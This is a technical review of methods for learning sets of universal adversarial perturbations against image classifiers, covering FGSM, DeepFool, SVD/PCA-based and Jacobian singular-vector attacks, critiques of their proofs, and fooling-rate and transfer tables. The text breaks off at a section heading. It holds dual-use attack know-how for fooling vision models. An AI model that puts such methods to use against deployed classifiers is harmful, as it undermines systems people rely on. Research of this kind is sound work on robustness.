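# Learning the set of adversarial perturbations: singular vectors, principal components, generator networks and GANs

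## Adversarial perturbations and what it means to learn their set

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a machine learning model give a wrong answer. Researchers have studied these perturbations most in image classifiers, neural networks that take a photograph and return one label from a fixed list. In a typical case from *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), a network recognises a whale in a photograph but returns "turtle" after the researchers add a faint pattern. Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep networks in 2013, and nobody has eliminated it since. NIST, the US standards institute, still treats defence as an open challenge in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that networks remain far less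 robust than human vision.

Most attacks compute one perturbation at a time. A smaller line of work tries to describe perturbations as a set: where they lie, how many independent directions they span, and whether a network can learn to generate them. *NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha et al., 2017) gives the usual reasons for doing so. Such a description would reveal more about a classifier's weaknesses than any single perturbation can, it might explain why perturbations transfer between networks, and it would provide varied perturbations for training more robust models with little computation spent on generating them.

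### Images, budgets and fooling rates

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 255, so the image is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. For an image x, the classifier computes a score for each class and returns the label k(x) with the highest score. This divides the space into regions of constant label, separated by surfaces called decision boundaries. A perturbation r is a list of the same length that is added to x, and the attack succeeds when k(x + r) differs from k(x). Many of the experiments below use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

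Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the norm used to measure it. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of the vector r, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, while the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The perturbation budget is the maximum an experimenter allows for one of these norms. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) notes that a popular choice for perturbations meant to work on many images is an L-infinity budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale, or 10/255 when pixels are rescaled to between 0 and 1. Perturbations with the same L-infinity norm can have very different L2 norms. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 image by 10 gives an L2 norm of about 3,900, whereas changing a single pixel value by 10 gives an L2 norm of 10.

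The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added. It ignores the true label, so changes from one wrong label to another and from wrong to right both count. Papers on defence more often report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly both without a perturbation and under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers can't test every allowed perturbation, so they run several strong attacks, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy.

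Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system and a black-box attacker as one with little or none, who may still be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between. In a common black-box strategy called transfer, the attacker prepares a perturbation on a surrogate model they can inspect, then tries it on the target. An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses in advance which wrong label the model should output, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. Nearly all the fooling rates in this section are for untargeted attacks.

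### Three ways to perturb a single image

Methods that learn the set of perturbations often start from the output of attacks on single images. Three of these attacks recur.

Training adjusts a classifier's weights θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the classifier gives the correct label y of an image x a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to x measures how the loss would respond to a slight change in each pixel value. The gradient attack moves x a step along this gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

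Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, kept only the signs. Their fast gradient sign method, FGSM, adds

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)),

which moves each pixel value up or down by the same amount ε. If the loss were linear in x, this would be the most damaging perturbation possible under an L-infinity budget of ε. The formula comes with an explanation of why small changes do so much. Consider a unit that multiplies n inputs by n weights of average size m and adds up the results. A perturbation that matches the signs of the weights raises the sum by εmn. The largest change to any pixel stays at ε however big the image is, but the effect grows with n, and n is enormous. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, an ε equal to the smallest step in an 8-bit image changed the label of a photograph. With an ε of 0.25 on a 0–1 scale, a far larger budget,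 FGSM pushed a simple classifier of handwritten digits to an error rate of 99.9%.

DeepFool looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, whatever its length turns out to be. For a linear classifier with two classes the answer is exact. If the label is the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, the decision boundary is a flat hyperplane, and the shortest way across runs straight at it:

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖².

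A deep network has curved decision boundaries, so DeepFool replaces the network near the current point with its linear approximation, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. When there are many classes, it computes the distance to the approximate boundary with each other class and steps to the nearest one. Finally, it lengthens the perturbation by 2% to move the point across the boundary. The procedure is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

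Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the two methods on CaffeNet, another ImageNet classifier. DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.27% of the image's L2 length and FGSM's averaged 3.5%, but DeepFool took about ten times as long to run (510 milliseconds against 50). The comparison of lengths somewhat favours DeepFool, because DeepFool minimises L2 length and FGSM does not, and because FGSM had to use a single ε large enough to make the network misclassify 90% of the images.

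FGSM and DeepFool return different kinds of vectors, which matters more for what follows than their difference in size. FGSM returns a vector whose entries are nearly all plus or minus ε. DeepFool returns a vector roughly perpendicular to the nearest piece of decision boundary, whose length is an estimate of the distance to it. Anyone looking for a pattern in thousands of these vectors will therefore have different data depending on the attack.

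### One perturbation for most images

Each of these attacks computes a new perturbation for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that a single fixed pattern v can change the label of most natural images. They built v by combining successive DeepFool steps.

Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and a sample of images, 10,000 in the main experiment, about ten from each ImageNet class. It adds v to each image x in turn. If this doesn't change the label, it runs DeepFool from x + v to find the smallest extra push Δv that does, and adds that push to v. The sum may exceed the budget, so the algorithm projects it back to the nearest vector that fits. Under an L2 budget, it shrinks v to the permitted length; under an L-infinity budget of 10, it clips each entry to the range from −10 to 10. It repeats passes through the sample until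 v fools more than a chosen share of the images. Several passes help because the push for one image, or the projection, may undo the effect on another. The resulting vector works well enough, but it may not be the best or the shortest.

The paper tested it on six ImageNet networks, using 50,000 validation images that were not used to compute it. The perturbation could have an L2 norm of up to 2,000, about 4% of the norm of an average image, or an L-infinity norm of up to 10. The resulting fooling rates are now dated. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) raises the loss directly by gradient steps, while adjusting both the images and the network's weights to make the network harder to fool. The last column of the table gives its fooling rates for the networks that both papers attacked.

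| Network | L2 budget 2,000 (2016) | L-infinity budget 10 (2016) | L-infinity budget 10 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | – |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | – |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 98.4% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 97.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 92.9% |

A random vector of L2 length 2,000 fooled CaffeNet on only 10% of images, so size explains little of an adversarial perturbation's effect. The ranking of networks by vulnerability also depends on the norm. VGG-16 is the most vulnerable of the six under the L2 budget but nearly the least vulnerable under the L-infinity budget of 2016. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a universal perturbation makes GoogLeNet assign most images to a handful of dominant labels, which nobody had chosen in advance.

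All six are older convolutional networks. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites recent studies in which universal perturbations designed for such networks had limitations on vision transformers, a later architecture, so the percentages do not carry over directly to current systems. *LAMP* (2026) still uses the idea, learning universal perturbations against models that take images and text together, with an L-infinity budget of 12/255.

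### Two sets under one name

The algorithm returns one vector v per run, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got a different v each time they shuffled the order of the images. For any two of five such vectors, the normalised inner product (the cosine of the angle between them) was at most 0.1, which they took as a sign of diversity. Mopuri and colleagues also looked at repeated runs of the method, but concluded that the perturbations were not very different.

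Both readings may be fair. The 2016 paper notes that its five perturbations show a similar pattern, and two copies of a repeating texture can look alike yet be almost perpendicular as vectors if one is shifted by a few pixels. An inner product of 0.1 is also higher than it sounds, because two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have an inner product of around 0.003.

If many perturbations work, it makes sense to speak of the set of them. Fix a classifier k and a budget ξ. The perturbation set contains every vector within the budget that fools the classifier, but this definition is incomplete until one says on which images. For universal perturbations, a workable version is

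U = { v : ‖v‖ ≤ ξ, and k(x + v) ≠ k(x) for at least a share 1 − δ of images x }.

Mopuri and colleagues define nearly the same set but don't specify what share of images a perturbation must fool. Read literally, their formula requires a perturbation to fool every image, and none of theirs does. The threshold matters because a set defined by a 60% fooling rate may be far larger than one defined by a 90% rate.

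For a single image x, the corresponding set is

S(x) = { r : ‖r‖ ≤ ξ, and k(x + r) ≠ k(x) }.

A universal perturbation is a vector that belongs to S(x) for most images x. Many papers instead run an attack A on a dataset x₁, …, xₙ and analyse the collection A(x₁), …, A(xₙ), which is neither U nor any one S(x). The collection contains only one vector per image, and that vector may not work on any other image. Patterns in the collection reflect the attack as well as the classifier and the dataset.

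Papers often merge the two targets, which is partly excusable because they are connected. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, found that if the image-specific vectors lean towards a common direction, a step along that direction is a good universal perturbation. But finding one member of U this way does not describe the rest. Even a method that summarises the collection perfectly may miss universal perturbations that no single-image attack would return.

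*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) uses a third definition, in which a perturbation set contains all the versions of an image that should count as equivalent to it, whether or not they fool a classifier. This set represents the changes a defender wants the classifier to ignore, while U and S(x) contain only perturbations that fool the classifier.

### Matrices, generators and three models of the set

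Let M be the matrix whose rows are n image-specific perturbations, each scaled to length 1. Singular value decomposition factors M into UΣVᵀ, where U (a matrix here, not the set above) and V have perpendicular columns of length 1, and Σ holds the singular values, which are non-negative numbers in decreasing order. The columns of V are directions in image space. The first, v₁, is the unit vector that makes ‖Mv‖ as large as possible. Each entry of Mv is the inner product of one perturbation with v, so v₁ is the direction that best aligns with the collection as a whole. Each later column does the same among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. If the singular values drop quickly, a few directions account for most of the collection.

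Principal component analysis (PCA) is the same computation after subtracting the average row. It returns the directions along which the collection varies most. Authors don't always observe this distinction, and Kamath and colleagues call v₁ the top principal component without subtracting anything. The singular value decomposition also applies to matrices that contain no collected perturbations, such as the Jacobian of a network layer, which holds the derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to the pixels. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) derives universal perturbations from the directions that such Jacobians stretch most.

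Another approach is to train a neural network G, called a generator, to turn a short list of random numbers z (the latent vector) into an output as large as an image. Mopuri and colleagues use ten random numbers. The last layer of their generator squashes and rescales each output value, which guarantees that every perturbation meets the L-infinity budget. After training, each new z gives a new perturbation in one forward pass.

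The best-known way to train a generator is the generative adversarial network, or GAN. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real samples from the generator's output, while the generator learns to produce output that the discriminator mistakes for real samples. The word "adversarial" here refers to this contest between the networks, not to adversarial perturbations. Real samples are plentiful for photographs, but there is no such collection for universal perturbations, only a test of whether a perturbation works. Mopuri and colleagues therefore replace the discriminator with the fixed target classifier and reward the generator for perturbations that fool the classifier and differ from one another.

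These tools represent the set in different ways. Singular vectors and principal components describe it as a linear subspace, all the combinations c₁v₁ + … + cₖvₖ of a few fixed directions. A subspace is easy to compute and inspect, but it must include the sum of any two perturbations in it and the negative of each one, even though −v may well push an image away from the boundary that v crosses. Only the budget limits the size of the combinations. A generator describes a curved surface instead. With ten latent numbers, its outputs G(z) occupy at most ten dimensions, as a ten-dimensional subspace would, but the surface can bend to follow the perturbations that work and avoid the sums that don't. Sampling z at random adds a probability distribution over the perturbations, so two generators may cover the same surface even if one draws nearly all its samples from a small part of it.

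The set S(x) is a solid region in the full 150,528-dimensional pixel space. A network's scores change continuously with the pixels, so if a perturbation within the budget pushes an image clearly past a boundary, every slightly different perturbation does too, whichever dimensions the difference lies in. Papers often call the set a manifold, a space that looks flat and has a fixed dimension when one zooms in on any point. Nobody has shown that this is true in any useful sense, and the set is not literally a low-dimensional manifold.

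Salvatore and colleagues measured something close to this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images with 3,072 values each. They sampled inputs that an ordinary network assigns to one class with over 90% confidence and computed the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal components. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 3,072 if it spreads evenly over all of them. It was about 3,060 for these samples and about 10 for natural images of a class. The samples started from random noise and had no limit on their distance from a real photograph, so they do not form a perturbation set in either sense above. Still, the result is a reason not to take "low-dimensional" as a description of everything that fools a network. One can reasonably claim that perturbations that fool the classifier are far more common within some small family of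 directions than elsewhere. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this claim by drawing random vectors from a subspace of singular vectors.

### How to judge a description of the set

A description of the set may include perturbations that fail or leave out perturbations that work. The fooling rate detects the first error if it is averaged over many samples. The 2016 figures are for single optimised vectors, whereas Mopuri and colleagues average over 100 perturbations for each target network and report the spread. This evaluates a model of the set better, because a model could produce one excellent perturbation and many poor ones.

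Omissions are harder to detect because nobody has a full list of the set to compare against. Researchers instead measure diversity, using the angles between sampled perturbations, how different they look, or how far apart they push the network's internal responses. The dispute over repeated runs shows that such measures can disagree about the same algorithm. Diverse samples can also leave much of the set uncovered, since a generator may produce a hundred quite different perturbations that all come from one part of it. This matters to a defender, who gains little from training on variations of one pattern while the attacker is free to use another. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network on a pool of ten universal perturbations, a newly computed one still fooled it on most images.

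Transfer to other networks is another test, and the one that matters most to an attacker without access to the target. In the 2016 experiments, transfer depended heavily on which network the perturbation was computed on. A perturbation computed on VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks on at least 53% of images, while one computed on GoogLeNet fooled them on 39% to 46%. High transfer suggests that a method has found weaknesses that networks share, but it does not show that the method has covered the original network's set of perturbations. A model that captured every peculiarity of one classifier might transfer badly.

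The methods differ in how much data and computation they need. With 500 images instead of 10,000, fewer than one per class, the original algorithm still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images, and Kamath and colleagues use 64. The original algorithm may have to solve a DeepFool problem for each image on each pass. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, learned a universal perturbation 13 times faster with a simpler optimisation method. A generator must be trained first, but each new perturbation then takes almost no computation, so the comparison depends on how many perturbations one wants. Zhang and colleagues, reviewing the field in 2021, counted the need for a generator as a drawback, because by then direct gradient methods reached higher fooling rates without one. This objection holds for an attacker who needs a single strong perturbation,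 but it does not settle which method describes the set better.

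## Principal component analysis of collected perturbations

Kamath and colleagues build a universal perturbation from the common direction of single-image perturbations. Their method, SVD-Universal, has four steps:

1. Take n images, 64 in the main experiment, and run a single-image attack on each.
2. Scale each perturbation to length 1 and stack the resulting unit vectors u₁, …, uₙ as the rows of a matrix.
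3. Keep the top right singular vector v of this matrix.
4. Multiply v by the length the budget allows, and add the result to every image.

The method needs no training images and no access to hidden layers beyond what the single-image attack requires. Scaling the perturbations stops a few long ones from dominating the result, though it makes little difference for FGSM. The top singular vectors of gradients and DeepFool perturbations concentrate in a few regions of the image, while the top singular vector of FGSM perturbations spreads over the whole image.

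Kamath and colleagues tested the method on the ImageNet validation set and gave the 2016 iterative algorithm the same 64 images. The table shows fooling rates and the L2 norm of the perturbation, both as an absolute value and as a share of the average image norm.

| Network | Norm | SVD-Gradient | SVD-FGSM | SVD-DeepFool | Iterative method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 18 (4%) | 12% | 10% | 12% | 11% |
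| VGG-16 | 32 (7.1%) | 19% | 17% | 20% | 20% |
| VGG-16 | 64 (14.2%) | 34% | 31% | 37% | 36% |
| VGG-19 | 18 (4%) | 13% | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| VGG-19 | 32 (7.1%) | 21% | 17% | 19% | 19% |
| VGG-19 | 64 (14.2%) | 38% | 30% | 33% | 31% |
| ResNet-50 | 18 (4%) | 10% | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| ResNet-50 | 32 (7.1%) | 16% | 14% | 17% | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | 64 (14.2%) | 28% | 24% | 29% | 28% |

With so few images, one singular value decomposition does about as well as the iterative algorithm. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the iterative algorithm, because Kamath and colleagues used it to compute one vector and rescaled that vector to each norm, whereas the algorithm normally optimises for a particular norm budget.

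All these rates are far below the 80% to 90% that the iterative algorithm reached in 2016 with 10,000 images and a nominal 4% budget. Different units may explain part of the gap. Kamath and colleagues give the average image norm as 450 for pixel values between 0 and 1, but an image with 150,528 such values has a norm of at most 388. A norm of 450 would fit images after the usual preprocessing, which subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation of about 0.225. In that case, a norm of 18 corresponds to roughly 1,030 on the 0–255 scale, half the 2016 budget, and the row for norm 32 is the fairer comparison. Even at norm 32, the rate on VGG-16 is only 17% to 20%, against 90% in 2016.

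The number of images matters more for the iterative algorithm than for SVD-Universal. Kamath and colleagues found that their method had about the same fooling rates with 128 or 1,024 images as with 64. On CIFAR-10, 100 images did about as well as 10,000. They present this as an advantage, which it is for an attacker with little data, but it also means that the method gains little from more images. Another method, which uses singular vectors of the Jacobians of hidden layers, already fooled these networks on more than 40% of images with a sample of 64.

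Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, had already applied the same method to a network that identifies how a radio signal encodes its data. They stacked normalised gradients for 50 signals and took the top singular vector. This vector lowered accuracy more than the iterative algorithm did and took 0.3 seconds to compute instead of 20 to 30. Each input has only 256 values.

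### A guarantee that depends on the sign

Kamath and colleagues also bound how much fooling power the method loses. Let C be the average of uuᵀ over all images, where u is the unit vector along the perturbation A(x) of image x. Let v be the top eigenvector of C. Its eigenvalue λ is the average squared cosine of the angle between u and v, which is 1 if all the perturbations lie along one line and 1/k if they spread evenly over k perpendicular lines.

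The proof assumes that the decision boundary near each image is a flat surface perpendicular to A(x), and that any perturbation reaching at least as far as A(x) in that direction also changes the label. Let ε be the length of the longest perturbation in the collection. For any δ between 0 and √λ, Theorem 4.1 states that

fooling rate of ±(ε/δ)v ≥ fooling rate of A − (1 − λ)/(1 − δ²).

An image is aligned if the cosine between its perturbation and v is at least δ in absolute value. The squared cosine is at most 1 for aligned images and at most δ² for the others, so when its average is at least λ, the share of images that are not aligned is at most (1 − λ)/(1 − δ²). Most images are therefore aligned when λ is high. For an aligned image, a step of length ε/δ along v is long enough to cross the boundary.

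With λ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5, the loss is at most 0.1/0.75, or about 13 percentage points, for a universal vector twice as long as the longest single-image perturbation. With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, the loss can be 0.9/0.91, or 99 points, so the guarantee is only about 1% even for an attack that always succeeds. Reducing δ lengthens the vector but never brings the permitted loss below 1 − λ, so the bound is useful only if λ is large. Kamath and colleagues plot the singular values for a CIFAR-10 network and find that they drop quickly for all three attacks, but this doesn't establish that λ is large, because the remaining energy could be spread over hundreds of directions.

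The proof has a more serious gap in its treatment of signs. It uses the absolute value of the cosine, so it shows that either +v or −v crosses the boundary for each aligned image, but a universal perturbation has to use the same sign for all images.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose two images have loss gradients (3, 1) and (−3, 1), and each image's boundary lies at distance 1 along its gradient. Then C is diagonal with entries 0.9 and 0.1, so v = (1, 0) and λ = 0.9. Both gradients align well with v, with cosines of 0.95 and −0.95. For δ = 0.5, the theorem gives a fooling rate of at least 87% for a step of length 2. But the fixed vector (2, 0) carries only the first image across its boundary, and (−2, 0) carries only the second, so either one fools 50% of the images.

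The proof establishes a bound for an attacker who picks the sign separately for each image. One of the two signs must work for at least half of the images the proof covers, so with a fixed sign the guarantee in the first numerical case falls from 87% to 43%. A full guarantee for a fixed sign would have to use the plain cosine instead of its square. If m is the average cosine between the perturbations and some unit vector, the same reasoning bounds the loss by (1 − m)/(1 − δ) for any positive δ below m. The vector that maximises m points along the average of the unit vectors uᵢ and can point in a quite different direction from v.

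### How many images the estimate needs

The attacker sees a sample of perturbations and not the whole distribution, so the computed vector only approximates v. Theorem 4.2 bounds the error. Suppose that the second eigenvalue of C is smaller than λ by at least γλ. For any accuracy α below γ, a sample of order

log(d) / (α²λ)

images gives, with constant probability, a vector within α/γ of v, apart from the arbitrary sign. Here d is the number of pixel values. It enters only through its logarithm, about 12 for ImageNet, which is why a method working in 150,528 dimensions can get by with so few images.

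The bound does not explain why 64 images are enough. With α = 0.1, the formula gives about 1,300 images for λ = 0.9 and about 12,000 for λ = 0.1, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem does not specify. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is weaker than their observations. A small sample may be enough because an attacker does not need to recover v accurately. If several leading directions all fool the network, the sample only has to yield a vector somewhere among them.

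### The best shift and the best direction

In *Universal Adversarial Directions*, Choi and Farnia (2022) let the attacker choose the sign of the perturbation separately for each image. All images share a unit vector v, called a universal adversarial direction, and the attacker adds τᵢv to each image xᵢ. The number τᵢ can have either sign, but its absolute value can't exceed the budget ε. The attacker looks for the v that gives the highest average loss when each τᵢ is chosen to maximize the loss on xᵢ.

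A first-order approximation shows how this differs from an ordinary universal perturbation. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss at image xᵢ. A small perturbation r changes the loss by about r·gᵢ, and if r is the same for all n images, the average change is

(1/n) Σ r·gᵢ = r·ḡ,

where ḡ is the mean gradient. The best r of length ε is therefore εḡ/‖ḡ‖. Gradients that point in opposite directions cancel, and only what they share remains.

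When the sign is free, opposite gradients no longer cancel. With a hard limit on τᵢ, each image would use the full budget in whichever direction raises its loss, for an average gain of ε times the mean of |v·gᵢ|. Maximising a mean of absolute values is not yet PCA. To get there, Choi and Farnia replace the hard limit with a cost of (c/2)τᵢ², which penalises large steps. The net gain for one image is then

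τᵢ(v·gᵢ) − (c/2)τᵢ².

It is highest at τᵢ = (v·gᵢ)/c, where it equals (v·gᵢ)²/(2c). Averaged over the images, this becomes

(1/2c) vᵀ [(1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ] v,

and the unit vector that maximises it is the top eigenvector of the matrix in brackets, or equivalently the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the gradients. Choi and Farnia bound the error from ignoring curvature. If ρ limits how fast the gradient can change, the true gain lies between (v·gᵢ)²/(2(c + ρ)) and (v·gᵢ)²/(2(c − ρ)). The approximation is good when the cost c is large compared with ρ, which means small steps.

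This is the same as SVD-Universal with the gradient attack, except that Choi and Farnia do not normalise the gradients. An image that the network classifies correctly with near certainty has a very small loss gradient, so it barely influences the direction they compute, whereas SVD-Universal gives every image equal weight.

### What centring removes

In the two-image example, the mean gradient and the top principal component point in different directions. The mean of the gradients (3, 1) and (−3, 1) is (0, 1), and a unit step along it raises both losses by 1. The average of gᵢgᵢᵀ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the top component is (1, 0), with 90% of the energy. Adding this vector to both images raises one loss by 3 and lowers the other by 3, so the average gain is zero. If the sign can be chosen separately for each image, both losses rise by 3, close to the 3.16 that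 a separate attack on each image would achieve.

Standard PCA subtracts the mean, which turns the gradients into (3, 0) and (−3, 0). The top component is still (1, 0), now with all of the energy, but the data no longer contain the shared direction (0, 1), which is the best fixed perturbation. The effect is worse with gradients (1, 3) and (−1, 3). Their uncentred top component is (0, 1), the mean direction and a good universal perturbation, but centring changes it to (1, 0), which achieves nothing on average as a fixed shift.

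In general, for any unit vector v,

average of (v·gᵢ)² = (v·ḡ)² + variance of v·gᵢ.

To first order, a universal perturbation benefits only from the mean v·ḡ. A universal direction benefits from both the mean and the variance, but centred PCA keeps only the variance. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) gives the matrix form of this identity and notes that if the top uncentred component is parallel to the mean, centring deletes it and moves every later component up one place. *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (2023) describes a folk theorem that the top uncentred component and the mean nearly coincide in direction when the mean is large. Whether it is large enough depends on the network and the attack, so each case has to be checked. Kamath and colleagues, Sadeghi and Larsson, and Choi and Farnia all leave the mean in, but library PCA routines commonly remove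 it, which matters when reproducing these attacks.

*Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) describes a nonlinear way to average perturbations using a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress data into a short code and reconstruct it. The autoencoder reduces each radio perturbation from 256 values to a code of four numbers. The attacker averages the codes of several perturbations and decodes the average into one universal perturbation.

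### Can a classifier undo the perturbation?

Choi and Farnia use a game to give a further reason to prefer directions. The attacker chooses a universal perturbation r, and the defender then chooses the classifier with the lowest loss on the perturbed images. Suppose that whenever the defender can choose a classifier f(x), it can also choose f(x + b) for any fixed vector b. The defender can then set b = −r and cancel the perturbation exactly, so every r, including r = 0, leads to the same final loss. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither side can improve alone) in which the attacker always plays the same nonzero perturbation.

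In a fully connected network, the defender can cancel r by adjusting the biases of the first layer. The assumption fits the convolutional networks in the experiments less well, because a convolutional filter uses the same bias at every position. To cancel an arbitrary pattern exactly, the defender would have to add a layer that subtracts the pattern from the image.

Adding a constant shift to the input fails as a defence against a universal direction v, because no single shift can cancel both +v and −v. Choi and Farnia prove that a version of the game based on the PCA approximation has an equilibrium in which the attacker plays one fixed direction. If several directions tie for the top singular value, the attacker mixes directions from the subspace they span. The proof requires a set of matrices, one for each available classifier, to be convex and compact, and there is no obvious reason for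 neural networks to satisfy this.

An equilibrium also need not harm the defender much. A defender who knows v can project every image onto the space perpendicular to v before classifying it. This removes τv for every τ and loses only the information the images carried along one of 150,528 dimensions. The game is also a loose model of transfer, since a network trained by somebody else has not adapted to the attacker's perturbation. The argument identifies a weakness of fixed shifts against a defender who has seen them, but the claim of better transfer needs experimental support.

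### Fooling rates and transfer

Choi and Farnia attacked six networks on each of several datasets, with an L2 budget of 10% of the average image norm. On ImageNet, their PCA-based direction fooled the networks on 90% to 97% of images. A fixed perturbation they computed by gradient ascent on the average loss reached 56% to 80%. Of the other methods, only GUAP came close to the PCA-based direction's rates, and it is not limited to adding a pattern to the image.

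They also tested the same direction with τᵢ = 1 for every image, which makes it an ordinary universal perturbation. It still fooled the networks on 87% to 94% of images, a drop of only two to four percentage points. So the sign problem in Theorem 4.1 is more a flaw in the proof than in the method, at least at this budget. A large step along v may cross a decision boundary in either direction, because an ImageNet network has 999 wrong labels for each image and the fooling rate counts a change to any of them.

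Two comparisons with other work make these numbers harder to interpret. The fixed perturbations seem to be a weak baseline, because they fooled CaffeNet on 77% of images and VGG-19 on 80%, while the iterative algorithm had reached about 85% on both in 2016 with a budget of 4%. The constant-size direction fooled VGG-19 on 92% of images at 10% of the image norm, while SVD-Gradient fooled it on only 38% at 14.2%. The two methods differ in normalisation and sample size, and perhaps in how they scale pixels, but nobody has shown which difference explains the gap.

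On CIFAR-10, Choi and Farnia compared PCA with gradient ascent on the exact problem that PCA approximates. With half the usual budget, PCA's direction fooled a ResNet-18 on 51% of test images, while gradient ascent's direction fooled it on 18%. The exact problem has many local optima, and solving an easier approximation can give a better answer.

*On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (Lei, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from attacks on neural networks that correct errors in transmitted data. The perturbations here were fixed, and the top component of the gradients did more damage than gradient ascent in every setting. In one setting, a decoder called ECCT normally failed on one block of data in about 2,200, compared with one in 1,700 under random noise of the same norm, one in 360 under the perturbation from gradient ascent,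 and one in 150 under the top component.

To test transfer, Choi and Farnia computed each perturbation on one network and applied it to the other five. The table shows fooling rates averaged over the six networks. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Dataset | Direction, own network | Direction, other networks | Fixed perturbation, own network | Fixed perturbation, other networks |
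|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79% | 44% | 55% | 30% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91% | 68% | 75% | 60% |
| TinyImageNet | 98% | 84% | 95% | 84% |
| ImageNet | 95% | 63% | 72% | 42% |

The direction transfers better than the fixed perturbation on three of the four datasets, but it also fools its own network more often. When transferred, it keeps 67% of its fooling rate on ImageNet, compared with 59% for the fixed perturbation. On CIFAR-10 both keep 55%, and on the other two datasets the fixed perturbation keeps slightly more. Most of the direction's advantage therefore seems to come from being a stronger attack, and outside ImageNet there is little sign that it transfers better relative to its strength.

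The direction is also harder to use, because the attacker has to choose a size and sign for every image. This requires a gradient from some model or a query to the target. Some query-based attacks search the space spanned by several principal components of a surrogate's gradients.

Choi and Farnia cite the angles between perturbations as further evidence that directions capture something networks share. On ImageNet, the cosine between the directions for two different networks was between 0.13 and 0.35 in absolute value, far above chance, while the fixed perturbations were almost perpendicular. But on TinyImageNet the fixed perturbations were also nearly perpendicular, with cosines of at most 0.05, and they transferred as well as the directions. Two networks can evidently be vulnerable to the same perturbation even when the strongest perturbations found for each are nearly perpendicular.

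## Singular vectors of a network's Jacobian

Khrulkov and Oseledets, in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, find universal perturbations without first collecting any from another attack. They pick a hidden layer, approximate it by a linear map, and look for the pixel pattern that changes the layer's output most across a small batch of images. They expect a large disturbance in one layer to carry through the later layers and change the predicted class. The method uses no labels and doesn't check during the computation whether an image has changed class.

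### The pattern that changes a layer most

Let f(x) be the layer's output for an image x, and let J(x) be its Jacobian, with one row for each unit of the layer and one column for each pixel value. For a small perturbation v,

f(x + v) − f(x) ≈ J(x)v.

Khrulkov and Oseledets measure both sides of this map with norms from one family,

‖v‖_p = (Σ |vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

which gives the L2 norm for p = 2 and approaches the L-infinity norm as p grows. A (p,q)-singular vector of a matrix A is a vector v with ‖v‖_p = 1 that makes ‖Av‖_q as large as possible, and this maximum is the (p,q)-singular value. With p = q = 2 these are the ordinary top right singular vector and top singular value. Doubling v doubles Av, so the attacker can solve the problem for length 1 and then multiply v by the budget.

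To make the perturbation universal, the method maximises the sum of ‖J(xⱼ)v‖_q^q over a batch of images. This is the same as maximising ‖Av‖_q^q, where A is the matrix formed by stacking the Jacobians of all the images in the batch vertically.

Here p is infinity because researchers usually limit universal perturbations in the L-infinity norm. With q = 1, all changes in the layer count equally, while a large q counts little except the biggest ones. Khrulkov and Oseledets chose q = 10 as a smooth substitute for infinity, citing the 2016 algorithm's high fooling rates under the L-infinity norm. This is a weak reason, because the 2016 experiments varied the norm of the perturbation and did not measure hidden layers. Setting q to infinity would also defeat the purpose, because the method would then maximise the change in a single unit on a single image. In the VGG-19 layer that gave the best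 results, each unit depends on a patch of only 16 by 16 pixels. With a finite q, disturbing many units on many images increases the quantity being maximised.

### The generalised power method

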